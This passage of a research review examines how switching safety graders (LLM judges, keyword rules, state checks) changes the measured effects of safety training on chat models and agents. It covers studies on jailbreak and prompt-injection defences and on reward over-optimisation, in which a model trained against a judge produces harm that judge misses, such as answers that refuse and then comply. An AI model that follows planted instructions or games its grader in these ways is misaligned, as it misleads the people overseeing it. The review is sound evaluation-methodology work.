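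Prompts also differed in ways that a single strictness adjustment could not correct. On average, telling the judge to assess the answer as a whole raised the measured rate for five models but lowered it for MiniMax M2, from about 3% to under 1%. Adding two more judge models reduced the average rank correlation to 0.74, but that experiment gave different judges different prompts, so it cannot separate the effect of the judge model from that of the prompt. Zhang had no human labels, so could not say which prompt was most accurate.

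The cutoff can matter as much as the wording. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight graders on 1,040 answers from two Llama models under an automated attack. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and its ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes but 1.3% when only scores of 5 did. The cutoff barely affected a second judge, which used a scale from 0 to 10, because it gave mostly extreme scores. Suppose that training made an agent's fully harmful answers only partly harmful, lowering their scores from 5 to 3. Counting only scores of 5 would show a large improvement, while counting scores of 3 and above would show none.

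The eight graders gave the same verdict on 89% of those answers, but the remaining 11% contained 39 of the 48 successful attacks that people had identified. When attacks rarely succeed, graders agree mostly on attacks that clearly failed, so their agreement is little evidence that they would measure the same change.

Replacing a rule with a judge model can change results much more. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a tool that sends attack prompts to a model and reports how many worked. Most of Garak's built-in graders search for particular words or patterns. The study re-scored about 23,000 prompt-and-answer pairs with a Grok 4.1 judge, which disagreed with the built-in graders on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories. Disagreement exceeded 50% in six categories and reached 97% in one. Two graders that disagree on 97% of answers would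 measure nearly opposite training effects, or little effect if each gives almost every answer the same verdict.

Erez and colleagues then found that their revised grading raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, measured against GPT-5.2's verdicts. Human labels on a sample supported GPT-5.2's reliability. In the "continuation" category, the original graders disagreed on only 1.3% of answers, so replacing every rule with a judge would add cost in places where it changes little.

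### Error that depends on the model being judged

These swaps would not threaten a before-and-after comparison if each judge made errors at the same rate for every model. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) provide the most extensive test of that assumption in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels for four open-weight chat models' answers to plain harmful requests and to four kinds of jailbreak attack. They then scored the answers with four widely used safety judges.

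On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy depended on which model wrote the answers. For plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy also varied by attack, but differently for each model. Plain requests were among the hardest cases to judge for Llama but considerably easier for Gemma, so researchers could not correct the scores with one adjustment per attack.

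The near-chance accuracy applies to difficult cases. To save money, the researchers asked people to label only the answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would score correctly. Accuracy across all the answers would be higher. The labels also provide little evidence about harmful answers that the other judge missed.

For training experiments, the judge's low accuracy is less worrying than the way its errors depend on the model being graded. In a ranking of 20 models, an error specific to one model moves that model up or down and leaves the other 19 in order. A training experiment compares only two models, so an error specific to either one shifts the measured effect by the full size of the error. The trained agent is also a new model, so nobody could have included it when validating the judge.

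It is unclear how much a judge's accuracy changes between an agent and its safety-trained version. The two share most of their training and may write alike, so the difference could be smaller than between Llama and Gemma. But safety training changes the responses the judge scores. Schwinn and colleagues did not test models with defensive training, which they name as a limitation. They suggest that judges might do even worse on models trained with circuit breakers, a method that teaches a model to produce meaningless text in response to unsafe requests.

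Using more judges may not solve the problem. For several kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. Their average scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

A judge whose flags are usually correct can still be poor at measuring change. On 596 chat answers with human labels, three general-purpose models prompted to act as judges were right about 81% to 94% of the answers they flagged, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. If these error rates stayed constant, the measured change would equal the true change multiplied by Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate), which can't exceed sensitivity. A true improvement of 20 points would therefore appear as at most 1.2 points under the judge that caught 6% of harmful answers and at most 13 points under the judge that caught 65%.

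A judge can get the overall success rate roughly right and still not be useful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 real successes and wrongly flagged 45 other answers. Its total of 58 was not far from the true 48, but its J was only about 0.23. If its error rates stayed constant, it would hide more than three-quarters of any improvement.

Very large effects can remain clear despite such errors. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used human raters to check a jailbreak defence. In one comparison, the raters judged the attack successful in all 20 sampled answers from the undefended model and in none of 18 from the defended one. In a checked sample of 97 answers, the paper's main judge made five errors, all false alarms. Errors at that rate could change the size of the effect but not its direction.

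### When a ranking survives a change of judge

Whether two systems keep their order depends on how far the new judge moves each one. Let s_A be the change in system A's score when judge H replaces judge G, and s_B the change in system B's. Then

gap under H = gap under G + (s_A − s_B)

Re-scoring reverses the order of two systems when the lower-scoring one gains on the other by more than the original gap. The table applies this rule to scores from three of the studies above. Each gap is the first system's score minus the second's. In the first two rows, Gemini 3.7 Flash replaces GPT-5 as the judge on the single-image robot tasks. In the next two, Gemini 3 Flash replaces GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini on the risky skills. The last two rows compare pairs of Zhang's prompts, picked because they give very different gaps.

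| Systems compared | First gap | Change | Second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small robot model, after and before safety training | +14.9 | −1.6 | +13.3 |
| Trained robot model and Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.7 | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | +8.9 | +8.8 | +17.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | +4.0 | −10.4 | −6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 | +5.0 | +10.3 | +15.3 |
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.2 | −9.0 | −1.8 |

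In each of the last four rows, the gap changes by about 9 or 10 points. Two of the rankings stay the same only because the change widens the gap. DeepSeek V3 is less safe than GLM-5 under all 12 of Zhang's prompts, so their ranking never changes, but the difference can be 5 points or 15 depending on the prompt. For someone deciding whether a training method justifies its cost, a threefold difference in the effect may matter as much as a reversal.

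Systems with widely separated scores tend to keep their order when the judge changes, as in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, so rank correlations also depend on which systems researchers include. Adding one very dangerous model and one very safe one raises the correlation without making comparisons between systems with similar scores any more reliable. An agent's scores before and after training will often be similar in this way.

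To apply the test to a training experiment, researchers need to know how much the new judge shifts the score in each arm. This is especially important if the original judge also supplied the training reward, because the agent may have learned to satisfy that judge in particular. In the robot benchmark, neither alternative judge moved any score by more than 1.5 points, so neither could reverse a gap of more than 3 points between two scores. In the risky-skill runs, the Gemini judge's shifts ranged from +2.4 points for GPT-5.4 to −11.3 for GLM 5.1. If training changed an agent's shift by that much, switching judges would change the measured effect by nearly 14 points.

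## Training experiments on agents scored by more than one grader

Few researchers have trained an agent to be safer and published its scores under more than one grader. The most detailed results are in Benjamin Plaut's *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, the source of the 84% figure quoted near the start. Plaut trained four open-weight models in several ways and published separate scores from two judges.

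### The ToolEmu experiment

Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. The agent calls a tool, such as a hospital records system, and another language model writes a plausible reply. When the agent finishes, a judge reads the transcript and a list of what could go wrong in that task. It gives a safety score from 0 (severe harm is likely) to 3 (almost no chance of harm) and, with a separate prompt, a helpfulness score from 0 to 3.

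Most of the requests are legitimate but risky, often because they leave out something important. In one, the user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote an existing order, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

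A state check would have no records system to inspect here, because the model that simulates the tools only writes text. Code could still search the log for a dose that the user never gave, but Plaut used only transcript judges. Like a state check, the judges' instructions treat risky tool calls that fail as harmless in most cases, so an agent whose dangerous calls keep failing can score well.

Plaut used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one marked as better than the other, to train the agents. The pairs came from 3,888 trajectories that 27 models and variants had produced on the 144 tasks. Two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored every trajectory. For each judge, Plaut paired trajectories on the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Qwen 3 32B's scores produced 11,073 safety pairs, and GPT-5 mini's produced 13,380.

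For each pair, DPO adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

y⁺ is the preferred trajectory and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a trajectory, π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy from before training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred trajectory becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than before training. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. Plaut used the common default of 0.1 and a lower value of 0.05. The figures below are for 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

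There were five training recipes:

- S: safety only
- H: helpfulness only
- S,H: safety first, then helpfulness
- H,S: helpfulness first, then safety
- S&H: both at once, using pairs ranked by the average of the two scores

Plaut trained agents on half the tasks and tested them on the other half, using three random splits. One judge labelled an agent's training data and a different judge scored the agent. Qwen 3 32B scored the agents trained on GPT-5 mini's labels, and GPT-5 mini scored those trained on Qwen 3 32B's labels. Plaut wanted to make sure that the agents had learned something general about safety, not just one judge's quirks.

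### What the two judges measured

Plaut's main results are averages over the two judges. The comparisons below come from splitting the published scores by judge and are not Plaut's own. The table shows average safety scores out of 3.

| Model | Qwen 3 32B: before | after S | after H | GPT-5 mini: before | after S | after H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 2.48 | 1.75 | 0.95 | 2.44 | 1.24 |
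| Mistral NeMo 12B | 1.54 | 2.56 | 1.88 | 1.21 | 2.21 | 1.19 |
| Phi 4 | 1.78 | 2.81 | 1.94 | 1.30 | 2.51 | 1.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.50 | 2.28 | 1.69 | 1.06 | 1.85 | 0.96 |

Safety training raised every model's safety score by at least 0.78 points under both judges. The average gain was 0.97 points under Qwen 3 32B and 1.12 under GPT-5 mini. Part of that difference is because GPT-5 mini gave the untrained models lower scores, which left them more room to improve on a scale that stops at 3. As a share of the distance from the untrained score to a perfect score, the gain was larger under Qwen 3 32B (67%) than under GPT-5 mini (60%).

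The judges disagree more about whether helpfulness training alone makes an agent safer. It raised all four safety scores under Qwen 3 32B, by 0.25 points on average. Only Llama's score rose under GPT-5 mini, and the other three fell by 0.02 to 0.14 points. Each score is an average of 216 runs, so drops that small could be due to chance, but the same pattern appears at a β of 0.1. A researcher using only Qwen 3 32B would report a safety benefit that does not clearly appear in GPT-5 mini's scores.

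The measured loss of helpfulness from safety training also depends on the grader, and the difference could easily affect whether a developer adopts the method. The S recipe lowered the average helpfulness score by 0.99 points under Qwen 3 32B and by 0.48 under GPT-5 mini. The agents' gain in safety was about equal to their loss of helpfulness under Qwen 3 32B, but more than twice as large under GPT-5 mini.

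For Llama 3.1 8B, the choice of recipe depends on the judge as well:

| Recipe | Safety, Qwen 3 32B | Safety, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| S&H | 2.70 | 1.82 |
| S,H | 2.56 | 2.22 |
| S | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| H,S | 2.19 | 1.97 |

Training on both goals at once produced the safest of these four agents when Qwen 3 32B graded them and the least safe when GPT-5 mini did. The other models showed no reversal this large. Safety training alone was the safest recipe for all four models under GPT-5 mini, but only for NeMo and Phi 4 under Qwen 3 32B.

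### How much safety survived helpfulness training

Plaut's headline result concerns the S,H recipe. Plaut defines persistence as

persistence = (safety after S,H − safety after H) / (safety after S − safety after H)

A persistence of 0 would mean that the second round of training undid the first, leaving the agent no safer than one trained only for helpfulness, and 1 would mean that the second round did not reduce the safety gain from the first. Persistence was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.90) when the two judges' scores were averaged.

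Persistence averages about 1.03 with Qwen 3 32B as the judge and 0.72 with GPT-5 mini. Neither value lies inside the published interval. At a β of 0.1 the figures are 1.04 and 0.69, so the gap is unlikely to be due to one setting. Most of the safety gain remains under either judge, which supports Plaut's conclusion. But later helpfulness training removed more than a quarter of the gain on average under GPT-5 mini, and none of it under Qwen 3 32B. Which judge is more accurate therefore matters when deciding whether to repeat safety training after each round of helpfulness training.

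### The agents changed along with the judge

These differences cannot all be attributed to the judges, because Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini scored different trained agents. Each judge scored agents trained on the other judge's labels. Only the untrained models have scores from both judges in the tables.

Of the two Llama agents trained on S&H pairs, the one graded by Qwen 3 32B scored 0.84 for helpfulness and the one graded by GPT-5 mini scored 1.56. Yet Qwen 3 32B had given the untrained model the higher helpfulness score, 2.36 against 2.15. The agent graded by Qwen 3 32B probably did less than the other, which would have given it fewer chances to cause harm. The training sets also differed in size, with 3,580 pairs from GPT-5 mini's scores and 2,093 from Qwen 3 32B's.

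To separate the two explanations, both judges would need to score both sets of trained agents. This would require more judging but no more training. However, every new score would come from the judge that had labelled that agent's training data.

The results that hold in both halves of the tables are more convincing because the training labels and the judge both changed. One such result is that safety training raised the score in all eight comparisons. However, the judges shared one set of instructions, so a gap in those instructions would affect every comparison.

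Plaut's data do include one true re-grading, because both judges scored the same trajectories from the models that supplied the training pairs. There the order of two OpenAI models changes:

| Model | Safety, Qwen 3 32B | Safety, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.77 | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.67 | 1.72 |

Plaut lists scores from two judges, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, for 28 untrained models and variants. GPT-5 mini scored 21 of them 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than Qwen 3 32B did, and it gave a higher score only to GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 was 0.10 points safer than GPT-4.1 nano under Qwen 3 32B but 0.38 points less safe under GPT-5 mini.

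One possible reason is that GPT-5 mini is stricter mainly about actions that agents complete. GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.2 3B were the least helpful models under both judges, and Llama 3.2 3B's safety score also fell less than usual, by 0.20 points. If this is right, GPT-5 mini would measure a larger effect of safety training even on identical runs, because the training made agents act less. The published scores are consistent with this, since GPT-5 mini scored the untrained agents 0.44 points lower than Qwen 3 32B did on average, and the safety-trained agents 0.28 points lower. The second comparison involves different agents, so it is only suggestive.

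### Why the untrained agent needs a second grader too

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, also used ToolEmu and found that changing the judge made almost no difference. However, they trained a guard and left the agents unchanged. The guard is an 8-billion-parameter model on the server that supplies the agent's tools. It predicts what a tool call would lead to, blocks calls it classifies as unsafe, and hides tools that could cause harm at the next step.

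With a GPT-4o agent, the guarded system's safety rate was 0.99 when GPT-4o judged the runs and 0.98 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The rates for two other agents also differed by 0.01 between judges. Wang and colleagues conclude that their results do not depend on the judge.

The published scores from the second judge, Claude, cover only guarded runs. Nearly all of those runs were safe, which left little room for the two judges' scores to differ. Under the GPT-4o judge, the same agent without the guard had a safety rate of 0.42, so the guard raised the rate by 0.57. If Claude's scores had put the unguarded rate at 0.60, the measured effect would have been 0.38, and the published comparison would not have shown this difference.

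The human check has a similar weakness. People agreed with GPT-4o's safety verdict on 97.9% of 144 ToolEmu cases, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.657. If each verdict was either safe or unsafe, these figures are consistent with one side marking six cases unsafe and the other marking three. So few unsafe cases can hardly show how well the judge detects harm.

An older experiment on chat models shows how much the untrained model's score can matter. *SecAlign* (2024) describes a DPO method that trains a model to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model print a particular word. One coded rule counted the attack as successful if the answer began with the word, and a looser rule counted it if the word appeared anywhere in the answer.

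| Attack and word | Rule | ASR before | ASR after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore" attack, "hacked" | Begins with the word | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| "Ignore" attack, "hacked" | Contains the word | 39% | 0% | 39 points |
| "Completion" attack, "hello world" | Begins with the word | 35% | 0% | 35 points |
| "Completion" attack, "hello world" | Contains the word | 91% | 0.5% | 90.5 points |

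The two rules give almost identical results for the trained model, but the measured effect is roughly three or four times as large under the looser rule. All or nearly all of that difference comes from the untrained model. The looser rule may overstate the attack's success, since a model can also use the word when quoting or declining the attack. Comparing the rules only on the trained model would have made the choice of rule look unimportant.

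### Agents diverted and attacks completed

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) extended this method to agents. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on requests that came with a planted instruction. The preferred answer carried out the user's request, and the rejected one obeyed the planted instruction.

One of their tests was WASP, which has 84 attacks on agents that browse the web and reports two success rates. The intermediate rate counts runs in which the attack diverted the agent from its task. According to *AgentWatcher* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, a language model judges whether this happened. The end-to-end rate counts only runs in which the agent completed the attacker's goal.

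| Agent | Diverted | Attack completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.2% | 2.4% |
| Trained with the earlier method | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Trained with the new method | 1.2% | 0% |
| New method, planted text always at the end | 6.0% | 0% |
| New method, training answers written by GPT-5 | 7.1% | 0% |

The new method reduced diversions from 17 runs to 1, a drop of 19 points, and completed attacks from 2 runs to 0, a drop of 2.4 points. A fall from 2 to 0 could easily be chance, so a researcher who counted only completed attacks could not have shown that the training worked. That researcher also could not have distinguished the agents in the last three rows, which the attacks diverted in 1, 5 and 6 runs.

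Completed attacks are rare here largely because the agents are not capable enough to finish them. The untrained Llama agent completed 2 of the 17 attacks that diverted it. Attacks diverted Gemini 2.5 Flash in 44.1% of runs, and it completed them in 14.3%. This gap is not grader error, because one measure counts diversions and the other counts completed attacks. But when an agent is weak, a check on completed harm can miss most of what training achieved. The same check would become more informative as agents improve.

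### Training that stops the agent from acting

Chen and colleagues also ran AgentDojo, which scores whether the agent carries out the attacker's task through its tools. The earlier training method lowered the attack success rate from 14.7% to 0%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 59.8% to 6.2%.

Chen and colleagues traced failures like this to the training data, in which the planted instruction always came last. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in AgentDojo was often the user's own request. In their example, the agent responded to a request about a rent payment with an empty message. The inactive Mistral and Qwen agents described earlier had the same problem, but here safety training caused it. When they varied the position of the planted text and had the original model write the training answers, the agent completed 84.5%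 of ordinary tasks. The ASR was 1.9%, higher than with the earlier method, so a comparison on ASR alone would still favor the earlier method.

The improved agent had a related problem on another benchmark, InjecAgent. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested its published weights on 100 InjecAgent attacks, using a format in which the agent writes its actions as text and a parser checks whether each output contains a valid action. In one setting, the trained model produced 95 invalid outputs, compared with 17 for the untrained model. Across their tests, most of the trained model's invalid outputs repeated the user's tool call without adding a next step.

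The benchmark's usual rule counts invalid outputs as failed attacks. Applying a second rule to the same outputs gives a true re-grading of a training experiment:

| Rule | Before training | After training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid outputs count as failed attacks | 46 of 100 (46%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 45 points |
| Invalid outputs left out | 46 of 83 (55%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 35 points |

The effect is large under both rules, but the estimate under the second rule is based on five valid outputs from the trained agent. Depending on how the invalid outputs would have been scored had they been valid, the true effect might be anything from an improvement of 62 points to a deterioration of 50. The extremes are implausible, but the range is too wide for this test to establish much about the trained agent's resistance.

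When Shilov and colleagues let the models use ordinary tool calls instead of text, the attack success rate was 16% for the untrained model and 5% for the trained one. The measured effect of training shrank from 45 percentage points to 11. They had also changed the layout of the prompt and which parts of it the model should trust, so the new scoring explains only part of the difference. The result still supports the claim that the training helps, and it gives a more realistic estimate of how much.

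The measured effect of the defence that Shilov and colleagues propose changes sign with the choice of grader. They left the model's existing weights alone and trained a small set of numbers that control how much attention it pays to untrusted text. In a test where agents summarised emails containing planted instructions, GPT-OSS-20B sent the attacker's email in 0.86% of cases before training and 0.37% after. The rate at which it correctly warned of the planted instruction also fell, from 11.0% to 3.1%. Training would therefore count as an improvement under a grader that counts harmful emails and as a deterioration under one that gives credit for warning the user.

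### Three training methods, two kinds of grader

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3.6-27B to resist planted instructions: the DPO method of Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning with a reward from a language-model judge, and its own method, which gives feedback on each word the model writes. The feedback comes from a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the same task without the attack and rates how likely each word would be.

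They measured resistance to attacks in text answers with a benchmark called SEP and in tool use with AgentDojo. Each SEP attack asks a question with a recognisable answer, such as the name of the river that runs through London. The grader first searches the response for the expected word, here "Thames". If it finds the word, two Gemini models each judge the response three times, and the attack counts as successful only if all six verdicts are yes. AgentDojo determines whether an attack succeeded from the agent's tool calls.

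| Training | ASR on SEP (text) | ASR on AgentDojo (tool use) | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 26.7% | 92.8% |
| DPO | 28.9% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 0.7% | 82.5% |
| Word-by-word feedback | 1.3% | 4.7% | 90.7% |

All three methods help on both benchmarks, but word-by-word feedback works best on SEP and reinforcement learning works best on AgentDojo. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their graders, and SEP counts an attack as successful if any of six phrasings works, so the change in ranking cannot be attributed to the grader.

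Lower activity may explain some of the reinforcement-learning agent's low ASR on AgentDojo, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The agent completed ordinary tasks at a rate about 10 points lower than the untrained agent. Under attack, however, it completed 79.2% of users' tasks, almost the same as the 79.8% for the agent trained with word-by-word feedback, so it was evidently still using its tools.

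Peng and colleagues added the judges because they found keyword matching unreliable. A response can contain the expected word inside a longer word, or quote the attack without obeying it. Scoring the same answers by keyword alone would have shown how much the extra judging changed each method's measured effect.

Requiring six yes verdicts protects against false alarms, but a small drop in the accuracy of each verdict could cause a much larger drop in the share of successful attacks the grader detects. Suppose the verdicts are independent and each has a 95% chance of being yes when an attack succeeds. All six will then be yes for about 74% of successful attacks. If training makes the remaining successes a little harder to spot, so that the chance falls to 90%, all six will be yes for only 53%. Repeated verdicts from one model are unlikely to be independent, so the real loss would probably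 be smaller.

A human audit suggests that this was not a serious problem. Reviewers confirmed all 33 attacks that the grader had marked as successful in one run of the test, and found no successes among 267 sampled answers that it had marked as failures. The audit covered only that run, so it does not show that the grader is equally accurate for the untrained model and all three trained ones.

### The missing comparison

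None of these experiments scored the same agent runs, before and after safety training, with both a state check and a transcript judge. WASP comes closest because it separates diversion from completed attacks, but those are different definitions of success. The robot benchmark *EmbodiSafety* tests the effect of changing the judge more cleanly, but it scored single decisions and had no state check.

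Existing tools allow a direct comparison of graders. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions for agents, freezes the environment at the end of each run. A coded check inspects the final state, a language model judges the full transcript, and a set of rules looks for traces of the particular attack. Under the judge's instructions, an agent that notices or quotes a planted instruction but declines it is not compromised, so the judge should not penalize a trained agent for warning the user. Running an agent through such a benchmark before and after safety training would measure the training effect under each grader on the same runs.

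## When the judge that scores the result also shaped the training

In reinforcement learning with a judge, the model writes several responses to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Harmful responses that the judge detects score badly and become rarer, but training doesn't discourage those it misclassifies as safe and may make them more common. The harm the judge detects therefore tends to shrink faster than the harm it misses. If the same judge then measures the result, it will probably detect a smaller share of the trained model's harm than of the untrained model's, which is differential grader error. Something similar can happen when a judge only selects training examples, because harm it misses ends up among the good examples.

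The general problem predates safety judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, whose labels are expensive. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels and then optimised a language model against the proxy. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the language model's KL divergence from its starting point, a measure of how far its output probabilities had moved, and then declined. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy's own score kept growing roughly in proportion to the same square root, so someone who had only the proxy's scores would have seen steady improvement throughout. Reward over-optimisation is the stage at which a higher proxy score comes with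 a lower true score.

### The share of harm a judge misses and the amount

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in safety training. They trained two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, mostly against Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. For harmful requests, the reward was one minus that probability. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard (the main reference) and gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses but never influenced the reward.

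A confident miss is a response that the reference judge calls harmful but to which Jev gives a harm probability below 7%. Lee and colleagues count these misses in two ways:

- The gate-pass rate is the share of harmful responses that are confident misses.
- The passed-harm rate is the amount of missed harm: confident misses as a share of all responses to harmful requests.

The two can move in opposite directions. The invented figures below are for 1,000 responses to harmful requests at each stage.

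| Stage | Harmful | Missed | Share of harm missed | Amount missed | Harm the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2% | 180 |
| After, concentration | 50 | 10 | 20% | 1% | 40 |
| After, escape | 50 | 30 | 60% | 3% | 20 |

In the second row, training has halved missed harm but reduced visible harm by a larger proportion, so the share doubles. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. In the third row, missed harm has grown, which they call escape. They count a change as escape when the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in the amount of missed harm lies above zero.

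The amount determines how far the judge misstates the training effect in percentage points. If false alarms stay constant, the earlier formula for net error reduces to

measured effect − true effect = amount missed after − amount missed before

The true effect in both scenarios is 15 points. The judge measures 14 points under concentration and 16 under escape, so a rising share alone doesn't mean that the judge has overstated the improvement in points, though the judge does overstate the percentage reduction. Under concentration, harm falls by 75%, but the judge measures a fall of 78%.

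### What training did to the missed harm

When Jev's probability was the reward, the amount of missed harm was lower late in training than in the first 50 steps in all 11 runs, according to Qwen3Guard. The drop was statistically significant in seven runs and unclear in four. The share, however, rose in 37 of 44 comparisons across the 11 runs and four definitions of harm. According to gpt-oss, the amount fell in 10 of the 11 runs.

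The table gives Qwen3Guard's figures for five of the Llama runs, early and late in training.

| Reward | Harmful responses | Share missed | Amount missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Jev's probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Jev, yes or no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
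| Jev, yes or no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |
| WildGuard's probability, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% |

Converting Jev's harm probability into a yes-or-no reward (1 if it was below 50%, 0 otherwise) produced escape in both runs. Missed harm rose by 1.5 points in the first run and 1.7 points in the second. In the first run, harmful responses fell by only 0.6 points, but a grader that caught everything except Jev's confident misses would have measured a fall of about 2.1 points.

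Lee and colleagues did not establish why the yes-or-no reward did worse. That reward gave the model less to learn from, since all eight responses to a harmful prompt earned the same reward 92% of the time, versus 70% to 75% for the probability reward. The increase was significant only on medical and mental-health requests, and grading with gpt-oss did not confirm that pattern.

The WildGuard runs show how a reference judge can miss the problem. WildGuard is an open safety classifier that replaced Jev as the source of the reward. Missed harm stayed flat in both runs under Qwen3Guard but rose in both under gpt-oss, significantly in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

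Human annotators found less harm in the confident misses than the reference judges did. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two runs that used Jev's probability. Only 13.3% of the confident misses, which Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, were harmful by the final human label. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstated the level of missed harm seven- to ninefold. The annotators often disagreed (Cohen's kappa 0.21) and never both called a confident miss harmful, so much of the disputed harm may depend on how harm is defined. Because the audit covered only the last 50 steps, it cannot show whether missed harm rose or fell by human standards.

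The best evidence that the training worked comes from HarmBench, which has its own classifier. Lee and colleagues added a reward for helpful answers to harmless requests, and Llama's attack success rate fell from 28.7% to 1.7% in one run and 3.3% in the other. Schwinn and colleagues found HarmBench's judge unreliable on difficult answers from the same Llama model, but its errors would have to change a great deal to produce a fall of more than 25 points. The classifier is less useful for detecting escape. Under the yes-or-no reward, the attack success rate on HarmBench still fell to about 16% in both runs, so the benchmark alone would have made that reward look successful.

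### The same judge for the reward and the test

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with evolution strategies, a method that makes slightly altered copies of the model, scores each copy's answers and moves the model towards the better copies. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers and visible reasoning during training, and also labelled the responses in the final test, using a simpler version of the same instructions. The unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, a drop of 5.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.6).

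The interval accounts for chance variation in the prompts and responses, but not for the possibility, which Latif and colleagues acknowledge, that the model had learned to satisfy Opus in particular. The model had many chances to learn this, because Opus issued about 3,000 grades for each of the 30 training prompts. In a separate check, Opus graded stored answers five times each and gave the same grade every time for 98.7% of them. This consistency does little to rule out the problem, because a judge with systematic errors would also repeat them.

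SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, provides some evidence from another grader, a fine-tuned judge that decides whether an answer fulfils the request. The share of requests it judged fulfilled fell from 38.5% before training to 19.0% afterwards. This makes it less likely that the whole gain is specific to Opus's grading, but the two measurements may have used different settings. Latif and colleagues did not have a second judge score the responses behind the 5.5-point result.

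### OLMo checkpoints under three judges

Latif and colleagues did compare judges on OLMo 3, an open model family whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Three of these checkpoints were the base model and two versions trained directly from it with reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and one on general tasks. That training did not target safety, but the comparison still shows what happens to the measured difference before and after training when the judge changes. The table gives unsafe rates.

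| Checkpoint | Claude Haiku | GPT | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| RL-Zero-Math | 46% | 41% | 20% |
| RL-Zero-General | 67% | 31% | 21% |

No two checkpoints rank in the same order under all three judges. General training made the model 17 points less safe according to Haiku, but 2 points safer according to GPT and 7 according to Opus. Mathematics training made it safer according to Haiku and Opus, but less safe according to GPT.

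Latif and colleagues say these figures illustrate that absolute rates vary more between judges than the order of the checkpoints does, and they report rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between judges. Judges can correlate this closely and still disagree completely about a few checkpoints. Some of the reversals may be noise, since one of the gaps is a single point and the paper does not say how many responses each rate is based on. Opus also declined to score some responses on sensitive subjects, and the researchers excluded those responses.

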